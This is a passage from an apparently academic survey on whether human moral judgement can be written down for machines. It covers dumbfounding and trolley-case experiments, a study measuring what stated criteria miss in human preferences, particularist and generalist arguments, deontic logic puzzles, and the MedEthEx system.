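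In the last experiment, 53 students answered surveys several weeks apart. Only 14 accepted that the siblings had done no harm and also held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had condemned the siblings. When interviewed, one withdrew her verdict and another gave up the principle about harm. A third explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves. The same ambiguity can affect an annotator's ratings. The fourth could not or would not resolve the conflict between his verdict and his other answers. Royzman and colleagues therefore report a dumbfounding rate of 1 in 53.

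That figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than the experiment can show, because only 14 of the 53 students could have qualified. Royzman and colleagues also accept that the students may have inferred that harm was likely because they already thought the act was wrong. Their belief about harm would then be a sincere reason but not the cause of their verdict. Still, the experiments show how easily an interviewer can make people look as if they have no reasons, which is a strong argument against treating the 68% as a measure of tacit moral knowledge.

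Even a genuine case of dumbfounding would not show that a person could not state the norm she was applying. A student who condemns Julie and Mark may be using the rule "brothers and sisters should not have sex", which she can easily state even though she cannot justify it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) make this point in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. Their experiment avoided the problem by first establishing which distinctions affected people's judgements and then asking whether people could name them.

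In one study, 332 volunteers on a website read pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that his body will slow it and save five people. In another, Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, saving the five, but the lever also drops a man onto that track, where the boxcar hits him. Evan uses the man's death as a means, while for Dennis the death is a foreseen side effect. Other pairs compared harming someone with letting the harm happen, or harm through physical contact with harm at a distance. The volunteers rated how permissible each act was on a seven-point scale. The average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17.

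Cushman and colleagues then showed volunteers pairs that they had judged differently and asked them to explain why. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference that could account for the judgments, even if it was not the difference under study.

| Distinction | Sufficient explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
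| Causing harm is worse than letting it happen | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm by physical contact is worse | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

Some volunteers may have rated two stories differently by chance and so had nothing to explain. That would be most likely where the average difference was small, as it was in most of the pairs about means and side effects. Cushman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, taking the size of the difference into account, and the contrast between the distinctions remained. So how well people can state the principle behind a judgement does seem to depend on the principle. The high figure for causing harm does not prove that volunteers used that principle to reach their judgements, as they could have worked it out when asked.

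A larger web study of about 5,000 people, *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), found much the same for means and side effects. Some 89% thought it permissible to turn a runaway train away from five people and towards one, while 11% thought it permissible to shove a man off a footbridge to stop the train. Among people who judged the two cases differently and gave usable explanations, 70% could not sufficiently justify the difference. People who had read some moral philosophy did better, but only 41% of them succeeded.

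These cases differ in several ways, so Hauser and colleagues also compared a pair that differed only in whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Three of the 23 usable explanations were sufficient. The coders had discarded many others because they were blank or added assumptions to the story. Royzman and colleagues' results suggest some caution about discarding explanations for added assumptions, since people may have been judging by an assumption that the researchers did not intend.

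### The comparison with grammar

English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but few can state the rule. Linguists work it out by collecting speakers' verdicts on many phrases. John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that describing people's sense of justice might be a similar task, and from 2000 John Mikhail developed this suggestion into a psychological theory. On this view, people unconsciously analyse an act into its causes, intentions and effects, then apply principles to that analysis. The principles that guide their verdicts are called operative, and the ones they give when asked are called expressed.

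The comparison has some support. Every demographic group that Hauser and colleagues could test drew the same distinctions between the researchers' cases, though most participants were American and all answered in English. Cushman and Greene (2011) add that some of the patterns are present in early childhood, as one would expect if children picked up moral principles without explicit teaching.

If the comparison with grammar holds, it weakens the argument that ethics can't be written down because people can't state the norms they follow. Philosophers described the distinction between means and side effects, in the doctrine of double effect, long before psychologists found volunteers who used the distinction but could not name it. A researcher may therefore be able to write down a norm that nearly everyone who follows it cannot state, just as a linguist can write down the order of English adjectives.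 Whether researchers could do this for all of ethics is a much larger question.

Moral judgement also differs from grammar. Speakers generally cannot state the rules of their grammar, but Cushman and colleagues found that volunteers could usually state one moral principle and usually could not state another. The researchers concluded that several psychological systems produce moral judgements, whereas Mikhail had proposed a single mechanism. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission and between means and side effect also affect how people represent non-moral events. People may therefore be applying general ways of understanding actions rather than a separate moral grammar.

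People also disagree about moral cases more than native speakers usually do about whether a simple sentence is grammatical. In the closely matched pair of cases that Hauser and colleagues used, 72% of people accepted the harm as a side effect and 56% accepted it as a means.

Ethics differs from grammar most importantly in how people respond when they discover the principle behind their judgements. An English speaker who learns the rule for adjectives does not conclude that she has been speaking badly, because the settled judgements of competent speakers largely determine what is grammatically correct. But one of Cushman and colleagues' volunteers decided that he or she had been "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man, and found the view hard to justify. Other volunteers named physical contact as the difference and then refused to endorse it. Since people can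 reject a moral rule after finding out that they have been following it, even a complete list of the principles behind their judgements would include some that they did not want a machine to learn.

### Measuring what stated criteria miss

Trolley cases test one distinction at a time. Another approach is to predict people's judgements from everything that anyone can state about them, then test whether a model trained directly on the judgements predicts them better. The articulability gap is the part of people's shared judgements that the trained model predicts but stated criteria do not. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated this gap using 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, with the data divided into 42 prediction tasks in seven domains: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism,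 fiction and humour.

The judgements were ones that people had already made for their own purposes. Some came from gatekeepers, such as reviewers who accepted or rejected a paper. Others came from experts who picked winners from a pool, and others from communities, through votes or citations. For each task, Spangher and colleagues compared three ways of predicting which texts people had favoured:

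- **Programs.** These check features of a text automatically, such as whether a change to some software makes a failing test pass.
- **Programs and written rubrics.** A language model also scores each text on criteria stated in words, such as whether the programmer's message explains what changed and why.
- **A fully trained model.** A language model learns directly from the texts and the human judgements, with the criterion scores available as well.

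The measure of success is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen unfavoured one. Guessing gives 0.5. For votes on short stories posted to a Reddit forum, the stated criteria (programs and rubrics together) reached 0.665 and the fully trained model reached 0.792. The criteria therefore improved on guessing by 0.165 and the trained model by 0.292, so the criteria captured about 57% of the preference that the trained model could predict. The other 43% is the articulability gap for that task.

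A gap could simply mean that the researchers had missed some criteria. They used four automated methods to propose criteria, drew on a collection of criteria that people had written, and kept searching until new rounds added little. To estimate what remained, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the fish in a second catch already carry tags from the first, the lake probably holds few others. Likewise, if nearly all the criteria proposed in the latest round have turned up before, there are probably few left to find. Suppose that the latest round improved prediction by $G$ and that a fraction $\mu$ of its proposals were new. The estimated limit on what further searching would add is then

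$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If the last round added 0.01 and a fifth of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most 0.0025. The formula assumes that the search finds the more valuable criteria first, so one rare but important criterion could make this limit too low. Spangher and colleagues checked the limit at 30 points partway through earlier searches against what those searches went on to find, and it held every time. It only estimates what searches of this kind would eventually find, so it would not count a criterion that an experienced editor could state but these methods would never propose.

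The trained model could also have an unfair advantage if it used irrelevant clues, such as the time of day when somebody posted a story. Removing the effects of such clues lowered its score on the Reddit stories by about 0.05, with an estimated floor of 0.73. The estimated ceiling for the stated criteria was 0.668, so a gap remains, but it is only about half the original difference. Better wording of the criteria, stronger judges and other ways of combining the scores did not close the gaps either.

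On average, stated criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks varied more. The share the criteria missed ranged from 8% to 28% in software and from 8% to 26% in mathematics, where people might expect everything to be checkable. Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%, depending on the task. Humour was hard to check with a program, but written criteria captured about 85% of what predicted votes on jokes.

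When two annotators looked at texts with large gaps, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but struggled to describe them further. Even with a good definition of "new", a judge who reads one story at a time cannot tell whether its plot is new, whereas a model trained on thousands of stories has some information about which plots are common. Part of the gap may therefore come from the judge's lack of experience rather than from knowledge that people cannot state. Spangher and colleagues regard such experience as part of what people absorb when they join a community, which is close to Collins's idea of collective knowledge.

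The gaps also tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Stated criteria did best on experts' selections and worst on community votes. In academic research, they captured 64% of what predicted prizes, 61% of what predicted acceptance and 58% of what predicted citations. Collins's account would lead us to expect this pattern, because it locates collective knowledge in groups rather than in single experts. But 28 tasks is a small sample, and tasks with more judges may differ in other ways, including what the judges know and what they reward.

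The missing part affected which texts the models chose. When the trained model and the stated criteria gave different predictions of which papers would be highly cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often. For votes on stories, it was right 1.5 times as often. In a further test on texts written by language models, the texts that the trained model rated highest did fairly well on the stated criteria, but the texts that best met the criteria were rated less well by the trained model. A system rewarded only for meeting written criteria might therefore miss some of what people value but have not stated. Spangher and colleagues did not test this by training such a system.

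They also do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge itself. They ruled out several other explanations for the gaps but did not show what the gaps consist of, and they leave open whether the trained models capture everything people know tacitly.

Their domains are also not moral ones. A vote for a story records that a reader liked it, but a social norm depends on what people expect of one another, and vote totals do not measure that. The data also include moderators' decisions to remove posts, which are closer to enforcing a norm but are a small part of moral life. The gap for moral judgements could be smaller, because people argue about right and wrong and so practise giving reasons. It could also be larger, because few of Cushman and colleagues' volunteers could explain why using a man's death to stop a boxcar seemed worse than causing it as a side effect.

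## Whether ethics can be written down as principles

The articulability gap depends on which criteria people have stated so far, so it might narrow if someone states better ones. Many philosophers think ethics faces a more permanent obstacle. Moral particularists doubt or deny that morality depends on principles, and many of them claim that no set of principles could ever cover every case. Generalists think morality does rest on principles, even if nobody has found them all yet.

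In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002), a pair of papers, Richard Holton defines codifiability more exactly in order to state what particularists should deny. On his definition, ethics is codifiable if there is a finite set of principles, each of finite length, from which every true moral verdict on any action, and no false one, can be deduced by logic alone, given a full non-moral description of the action. Both the number of principles and their length must be finite, because an infinite set of principles could list every possible action with its verdict, and so could a single principle of infinite length.

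*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more demanding definition than Holton's. This definition requires rules that "the morally uneducated person could competently apply in any situation". Utilitarianism, which requires people to do whatever produces the most happiness, would meet Holton's definition if it were true. It would fail the more demanding one because nobody can work out all the effects of an act.

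The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains what counts as success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful advice for an investor. Utilitarians usually treat the greatest happiness as a standard and leave everyday decisions to rules of thumb such as keeping promises. Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on maxims they could will as universal laws, and he seems to have meant it as both a standard and a guide.

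A guide can be useful without being an algorithm. "Be considerate to the people behind you" helps a customer who already knows what is considerate. A machine without that knowledge would need a stricter guide, with conditions it could check. So an engineer would gain little from learning that a true standard existed if nobody could apply it. Good guides might also work quite well for a narrow task, even if ethics as a whole had no complete standard.

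### The list that nobody counts as a principle

Most particularists accept that there is a complete list of correct verdicts, because they accept supervenience, the claim that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If one customer may go to the front of the queue and another may not, something else about the two cases must differ, such as what the customers want or how ill they are. Holton points out that if $D$ is a complete description of a situation and $V$ is the correct verdict on it, "whenever $D$, then $V$" is true without exception. A list with one such statement for every possible situation would cover all of ethics.

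Philosophers on both sides generally agree that these statements are not principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons: they contain irrelevant information, together they form an enormous string of alternatives, and they explain nothing. The entry for the customer who dropped his spoon would include the colour of his socks, so it would apply only to exact duplicates. It also would not show that the spoon, unlike the socks, mattered. The imaginary table of queue cases with twenty yes-or-no features was much more helpful because somebody had already chosen which features to include.

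Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that right acts must share a pattern. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, they reason that people have finite minds yet learn to apply the word "right" to new cases, which would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common. Dancy replies that people could learn the word from typical examples, as they learn "bird" even though some birds, such as penguins, are atypical. Even if right acts do share a pattern, people might learn it without being able to state it.

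### McDowell's argument from the virtuous person

Particularists often trace their view to Aristotle, who warned against seeking more exactness in ethics than the subject allows. He held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part" and that judgement in particular cases depends on perception. Scholars disagree about whether this makes him a particularist, because a rule that holds for the most part might be an unfinished version of one that always holds.

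McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, develops Aristotle's view into an argument about what a virtuous person knows. It has roughly these steps:

1. A kind person reliably knows what kindness requires of her.
2. If this knowledge could be codified, each of her verdicts would follow from general principles and a description of the situation.
3. However carefully she drew up such principles, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind.
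4. Her knowledge therefore cannot be codified.

Kindness usually involves attention to people's feelings. But sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right to something, not that another will be upset if she gets it, and a kind person has to be able to tell when. In another of McDowell's examples, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She notices both the party and the friend's distress, but the distress stands out to her as the fact to act on. A ranking of concerns could replace this perception only if someone could draw it up in advance for every situation, which McDowell thinks is impossible.

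The argument depends most on its third step, for which McDowell gives little direct support. He says that codification should seem "quite implausible" to anyone without prejudice, then spends much of the paper attacking that prejudice, the belief that people can judge consistently only by following a rule that someone could formulate. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following, he argues that even continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If he is right, consistent moral judgement doesn't require a code, but one might still exist, just as the number series has the rule "add 2". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this kind of argument may apply wherever people use concepts or reason. If so, it threatens the categorical imperative no more than it threatens a basic rule of logic, and Kantians have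 little reason to worry.

The third step also has a rival explanation. A kind person might disagree with her own code because she had described her practice badly. Generalists note that people can "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar has rules. McDowell objects that unstated moral rules would make moral learning mysterious. Pupils judge new cases correctly after seeing and discussing a few examples, and he doubts that they could have guessed a universal formula that nobody can state. He finds it more plausible that teaching makes them sensitive to new similarities, against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life. But children also learn grammar from examples, and linguists have still written down much of it.

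Particularists also appeal to the history of moral philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, brilliant people have searched for true moral principles throughout that history without reaching wide agreement on any, and one explanation is that there are none to find. This is weak evidence, because people also disagree about particular cases. If two philosophers disagree about whether a given lie is wrong, they will probably reject each other's principles about lying, even if one of those principles is true.

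### Reasons that change direction

W. D. Ross offered a compromise in 1930. He thought it pointless to look for exceptionless principles about what people should do overall, but believed that certain kinds of act always count as duties to some extent. Philosophers now call such considerations pro tanto reasons. They count for or against an act, but other reasons can outweigh them. On this view, a lie that saves a life may be right, but the fact that it is a lie still counts against it.

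Jonathan Dancy rejects even these more modest principles because he accepts holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet. If someone lies in a bluffing game whose rules permit lying, Ross could say that something outweighs the wrongness of the lie, but on Dancy's view the fact that the statement is a lie may not count against making it at all.

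Holists therefore distinguish the reason from the conditions that affect it. A receptive audience enables a remark's funniness to count in its favour. The offence the remark would cause may prevent its funniness from counting, and an unduly sombre mood may make it count for more. Opponents reply that these conditions are parts of a larger reason, which always counts the same way. Cullity discusses enjoyment, which usually counts in favour of an act, but not when a sadist enjoys cruelty. His opponents might say that the real reason is "non-sadistic enjoyment". But people also enjoy harm they did not cause, or pointless destruction, and the only short way to exclude every bad case may be to specify "innocuous" enjoyment. Calling enjoyment innocuous is already a moral judgement, so the revised reason is little use to someone trying to write ethics down in non-moral terms.

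The argument from holism to particularism runs as follows:

1. Any feature that is a reason in one case may fail to be a reason, or may count the other way, in another.
2. A true moral principle would have to pick out a feature that always counts the same way.
3. There are therefore no true moral principles.

The second premise is false, as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out. A principle can specify when a feature counts. For example, a principle might be that funniness favours a remark if the audience will enjoy it and it will offend nobody, and otherwise does not count. Similarly, Kant arguably thought that happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law.

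Holton makes the same point with a worm compost heap. Adding something alkaline helps a heap that is too acid and harms one that is already too alkaline, so the same material can be good or bad depending on the context. Suppose the ideal pH is 7, where higher numbers are more alkaline, and that a handful of lime raises it by 1. Lime improves a heap at 5 and damages a heap at 8. Yet one short rule covers both. If the heap is at $h$ and the material changes its pH by $a$, adding the material improves the acidity exactly when

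$$|h+a-7| < |h-7|$$

A real compost rule would also have to mention the amount of material and the number of worms, but it would still be finite.

Dancy replies that even if principles were compatible with holism, they would be "cosmic accidents", true by luck. Generalists answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, a principle linking the two is no accident, even though pleasure alone would count in some cases and not in others. Holism therefore seems to leave open whether ethics can be codified. Cullity treats holism and codifiability as logically independent, and notes that Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz deny that there are exceptionless principles while also denying that the same consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another.

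Selim Berker argues that particularists cannot easily explain what "counting in favour" means if they combine holism with the claim that no finite rule determines how the reasons in a case add up to a verdict. A weight in one pan of a balance counts towards that side going down because there is a rule for what the weights do together. If particularists supplied such a rule for moral reasons, Berker says, they would be committed to many exceptionless principles.

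### Exceptions to exceptions

Holton says that particularists can get from holism to the conclusion that ethics cannot be codified only by adding the claim that there are infinitely many relevant considerations. They usually support this claim with what he calls the supersession argument. Whatever principle someone proposes, it seems possible to think of a further feature that would reverse the verdict. Killing is wrong, for example, but not in self-defence, unless the defender overreacts, and so on.

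The argument generalises a long way from the principles that people have tried. The ease of finding an exception to "killing is wrong" is weak evidence that a principle with four hundred clauses would have exceptions too. They might run out, or become so rare that nobody would ever meet one. But Holton's definition may be stricter than a developer needs, since a code that would take a million years to finish is as useless to her as one that could never be finished. Holton remarks that the particularist's worry remains even if the range of possible actions is just too large to survey.

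Another response is to build the possibility of exceptions into the principle, as in "other things being equal, lying is wrong". Mark Lance and Margaret Little read such principles as claims about privileged or normal conditions, like "tigers have stripes", which an albino tiger does not refute. Lying is wrong in normal conditions, but conditions are not normal when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding, or when deception is part of the fun of a game. Pekka Väyrynen also defends hedged principles, and argues that they are enough to account for moral knowledge. McKeever and Ridge go further and argue that a wise person who can judge a full range of new cases must be relying on a finite number of reasons, which a finite number of conditions affect in regular ways. Critics reply that this exaggerates what wise people can do, because their skill might fail in utterly unfamiliar circumstances.

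Hedged principles are a better description than exceptionless ones of how people teach children about lying. They are less helpful to a programmer, because someone or something still has to determine whether conditions are normal. Default logics let a machine draw a conclusion and withdraw it when an exception comes up, but somebody has to supply the exceptions.

Holton proposes a position he calls principled particularism, on which every true verdict follows from some principle but no finite set of principles yields all the verdicts. If $v$ stands for a true moral verdict and $X$ for a finite set of true principles, the difference is one of order:

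$$\text{Codifiability:}\quad \exists X\,\forall v\ (X \text{ and the non-moral facts entail } v)$$

$$\text{Holton's claim:}\quad \forall v\,\exists X\ (X \text{ and the non-moral facts entail } v)$$

Similarly, every door in an endless corridor could have a key even though no finite bunch of keys opened them all.

The supersession argument threatens this position too. If a verdict follows logically from some premises, adding more premises cannot stop it following, yet learning that a killing was in self-defence seems to undo the verdict that it was wrong. Holton therefore adds a clause, "that's it", meaning that no further true principle and facts supersede the ones in the argument. The argument then runs: this is a killing; if something is a killing and that's it, you should not do it; that's it; so you should not do this. If the killing was in self-defence, the argument is still valid,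 but its third premise is false.

The clause could make principles trivial. Someone could insert an irrelevant truth such as "grass is green" into a good principle to produce a longer argument that technically supersedes a bad one, and the bad principle would then count as true for lack of a counterexample. Holton replies that a statement with unnecessary clauses is not a moral principle, though he admits that the details are not obvious. He also compares ethics with arithmetic, where Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms is enough to deduce all the truths and no falsehoods, yet nobody concludes that arithmetic is arbitrary or impossible to learn. The comparison is a good answer to the charge that particularism would make ethics chaotic, but it does not support the claim that ethics is uncodifiable, because particularists have no proof like Gödel's.

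Holton thinks principles are good for justifying a verdict but help little in finding one, because nobody can be sure which principles to start from. A machine with a long list of principles could construct a valid argument for sending a customer to the back of the queue, but it would still need a way to tell whether "that's it" was true, or whether the customer was about to faint.

### The argument against moral machines

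Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used uncodifiability to argue against autonomous weapons, which would make their own decisions about whom to target. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructs the argument in this form:

1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
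3. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues meant this as an objection that better technology would not remove. They defended the second premise by citing McDowell, Dancy and others, including philosophers who accept moral principles but think people need judgement to apply them. They said much less about the first premise, which rests on the idea that robots follow step-by-step instructions from their designers. They also cited Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that such instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

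The first premise conflates two meanings of "code". A computer follows code in the sense of a program, but the code that particularists think impossible is a set of moral principles. The argument connects the two only if whatever a machine does in a moral case must rest on moral principles that someone has written. Some designs do work this way. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) assumes that people have chosen a set of principles $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_m$ to constrain a system's decisions, and arranges them in a hierarchy. If particularists are right, a machine that relied only on such a list would eventually face a case in which the list gave the wrong answer.

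The extra premise is false for systems that learn from examples. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that Purves and colleagues overlooked machine learning, in which programmers specify how the system should generalise from cases rather than which moral principles it should follow. Developers can train a language model this way without writing any instruction about killing or queues.

A defender of the argument could reply that the trained model's list of numbers is itself a code. If those numbers count as a set of principles, uncodifiability does imply that no such model could get every case right. But the second premise is then much stronger than anything McDowell or Dancy argued for. They doubted that people could capture ethics in general statements, and their examples give no reason to think that every finite computation must fail. The stronger premise might also imply that human beings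 can't get every case right, if a finite computation could reproduce what a brain does. If a principle has to be a statement that explains why an act is right, the second premise is more plausible, but the first is not convincing, because a trained model can produce verdicts without containing any principles.

Also, no one expects a person to get every case right. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical human soldier, who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads what he sees, with a weapon that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues accept that such weapons might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution, but reply that a weapon would still not be acting for the right moral reasons, which they think just war theory requires. This separate objection would apply even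 if ethics were fully codifiable and the weapon followed the code perfectly.

Only some later critics of moral machines have relied on the missing premise. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, still attributes the limits of autonomous weapons to "the restrictions of their coding". Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, uses uncodifiability only against machines that work from the top down. He argues that machines that learn from examples may generalise in undesirable ways, because they do not share the form of life that lets people draw the right lesson from an example. He thinks artificial moral agents may still be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to the particular case matters less.

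## Moral reasoning in formal logic and its limits

A developer who wants to program ethical principles directly needs a language exact enough for a machine, and formal logic is the obvious candidate. Its rules use only the form of statements to determine what follows from them, so a program can apply the rules without knowing what the statements are about. Deontic logic extends ordinary logic, which covers what is the case, with symbols for what ought to be the case. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* to the field traces it to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright.

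### Going to help and telling the neighbours

In standard deontic logic, $Op$ means "it ought to be that $p$". The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and $p \rightarrow q$ means "if $p$, then $q$" in a thin sense: it is false only when $p$ is true and $q$ is false. Two of the system's principles are

$$\text{K:}\quad O(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (Op \rightarrow Oq) \qquad\qquad \text{D:}\quad Op \rightarrow \neg O\neg p$$

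By axiom K, if it ought to be that you ring whenever you are late, and you ought to be late, then you ought to ring. Axiom D prevents anything from being both obligatory and forbidden. The system also makes every logical truth obligatory, including "it rains or it doesn't". Uzquiano, in *Deontic Logic*, thinks one may reasonably question this.

Roderick Chisholm found a more serious problem in 1963. His four sentences, with $g$ for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and $t$ for "Jones tells them he is coming", are:

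1. Jones ought to go: $Og$.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: $O(g \rightarrow t)$.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: $\neg g \rightarrow O\neg t$.
4. He doesn't go: $\neg g$.

All four sentences could easily be true together. But by K, the first two imply $Ot$, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours. The last two imply $O\neg t$, so he ought not to tell them. D rules out having both, so the four sentences are jointly inconsistent. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that reasoned this way could conclude that Jones ought to burn down his neighbours' house.

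The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when somebody has failed in another duty. Ethics can hardly do without such obligations. For example, a customer who has pushed into a queue needs one to know what to do next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists apology, compensation and punishment among the matters they cover.

Dropping D allows duties to conflict, but Nair and Horty (2014) show in *The Logic of Reasons* why this repair isn't enough. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. If you ought to meet him, you ought to do anything that meeting him entails, so you ought to meet him or throw him into a canal. You also ought not to meet him. The only way to satisfy both requirements is to throw Sam into a canal, so you ought to do that.

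Rewriting the sentences doesn't work well either. If the second becomes $g \rightarrow Ot$, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, because an "if" statement in this logic is true whenever its first part is false. If the third becomes $O(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$, it follows from the first. In English, none of the sentences follows from the others.

Most logicians have therefore looked for a better way to formalise "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* describes a choice between letting facts trigger a conditional duty and letting only other duties do so. If facts alone are enough, then Jones, who is staying at home, ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming, which seems right. But under the rule "if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently", the mere fact that Doe is going to kill her would oblige him to do it gently,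 although he could still choose not to kill her. Letting only other duties trigger a conditional duty avoids this result but leaves Jones without useful advice. A compromise lets facts trigger duties once nobody can change those facts, for instance when it is too late for Jones to set out. José Carmo and Andrew Jones separate what ought ideally to happen from what an agent actually ought to do, which removes the contradiction, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here.

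So logicians can express Chisholm's sentences consistently in more than one system. But these systems imply different obligations for Jones and Doe, and people still have to use their moral judgement to choose the system whose answers look right.

### A lunch promise and a drowning man

In standard deontic logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Richard Holton added "that's it" to his moral arguments because of this same feature. John Horty instead treats a reason as a default, a rule that supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. In Nair and Horty's example, you have arranged to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you come across your friend Max drowning in a canal.

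Let $P$ stand for your promise, $M$ for Max's drowning, $L$ for meeting Emma and $R$ for rescuing Max. The facts are $P$, $M$ and $\neg(L \wedge R)$, since you cannot do both. There are two defaults, and the second is stronger:

$$\delta_1: P \leadsto L \qquad \delta_2: M \leadsto R \qquad \delta_1 < \delta_2$$

A default comes into play when its premise holds. The program then looks for a set of defaults to act on. Roughly, the set should include every default in play, except any that contradicts the rest of the set or that a stronger default in play opposes. Here there are four sets to try:

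- The empty set fails, because it leaves out $\delta_2$, which nothing opposes.
- $\delta_1$ alone fails, because the stronger $\delta_2$ supports an act that rules out lunch.
- Both together fail, because you cannot do both.
- $\delta_2$ alone passes.

You therefore ought to rescue Max, and so ought not to meet Emma. If Max were safely on the bank, only $\delta_1$ would apply and you ought to go to lunch. Adding the fact that he is drowning removes that conclusion, as it should. Without the ordering, $\delta_1$ alone and $\delta_2$ alone would both pass, and the logic would provide no way to choose between them.

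Now suppose that nobody is drowning but Emma rings to release you from your promise. The promise stops counting as a reason, even though nothing outweighs it. Philosophers call this undercutting, and Nair and Horty argue that the idea of weighing reasons cannot explain it. In Horty's system, one default can cancel another. If $E$ stands for Emma's call, the rule $E \leadsto \text{Out}(\delta_1)$ makes the promise default $\delta_1$ "out", which means it no longer applies.

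Cancelling defaults are enough to reproduce holism, on which a reason can change direction from case to case. Three rules cover lying in a bluffing game:

$$\delta_3: \text{lie} \leadsto \text{don't say it} \qquad \delta_4: \text{game} \leadsto \text{Out}(\delta_3) \qquad \delta_5: \text{lie and game} \leadsto \text{say it}$$

Outside the game, the fact that a statement is a lie counts against making it. Inside the game, $\delta_4$ cancels that reason, and $\delta_5$ makes the same fact count in favour. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* applies his account to Jonathan Dancy's argument for particularism. As with the lime and the compost heap, a short list of rules can cover a reason that changes direction, though a particularist can still say that the list of cancelling rules would never end.

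The difficult moral judgements are in the ordering and the cancelling rules, and somebody has to supply both. *Reasons as Defaults* allows a machine to derive the ordering, but only from further defaults. The facts can also need working out before the reasons are compared. For example, whether lunch and the rescue exclude each other may depend on how quickly you can get a taxi afterwards. Nair and Horty say that a logic of reasons need not consider which reasons actually hold.

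### Learning a principle from ethicists

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson tried to derive the missing principle from ethicists' verdicts. Their program MedEthEx dealt with medical ethics, and GenEth extended the method to other fields. Both used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

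MedEthEx considered whether a health worker whose patient refuses a recommended treatment should accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Four simplified cases show how the learning works.

| Is the refusal fully autonomous? | Harm if she accepts it | Benefit lost if she accepts it | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | some | some | try again |
| yes | severe | severe | accept |
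| no | none | little | accept |
| no | none | a great deal | try again |

The search can start from the rule "always try again", which gets the second and third cases wrong. Adding "if the refusal is not fully autonomous" corrects the second. Adding "and accepting it would cause harm" corrects the third, but the rule then misses the fourth, so the program adds a great loss of benefit as an alternative to harm. The resulting rule is that the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or lose a great deal of benefit. The principle the Andersons reported for MedEthEx has this form.

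The ethicists did not have to state that rule, but they had to supply nearly everything else. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) describes how the Andersons assumed a set of duties, following W. D. Ross, and how ethicists then rated on a fixed scale how far each action satisfied or violated each duty and indicated which action was preferable. GenEth required less to be fixed in advance, because the relevant features and duties could come out of a dialogue with an ethicist.

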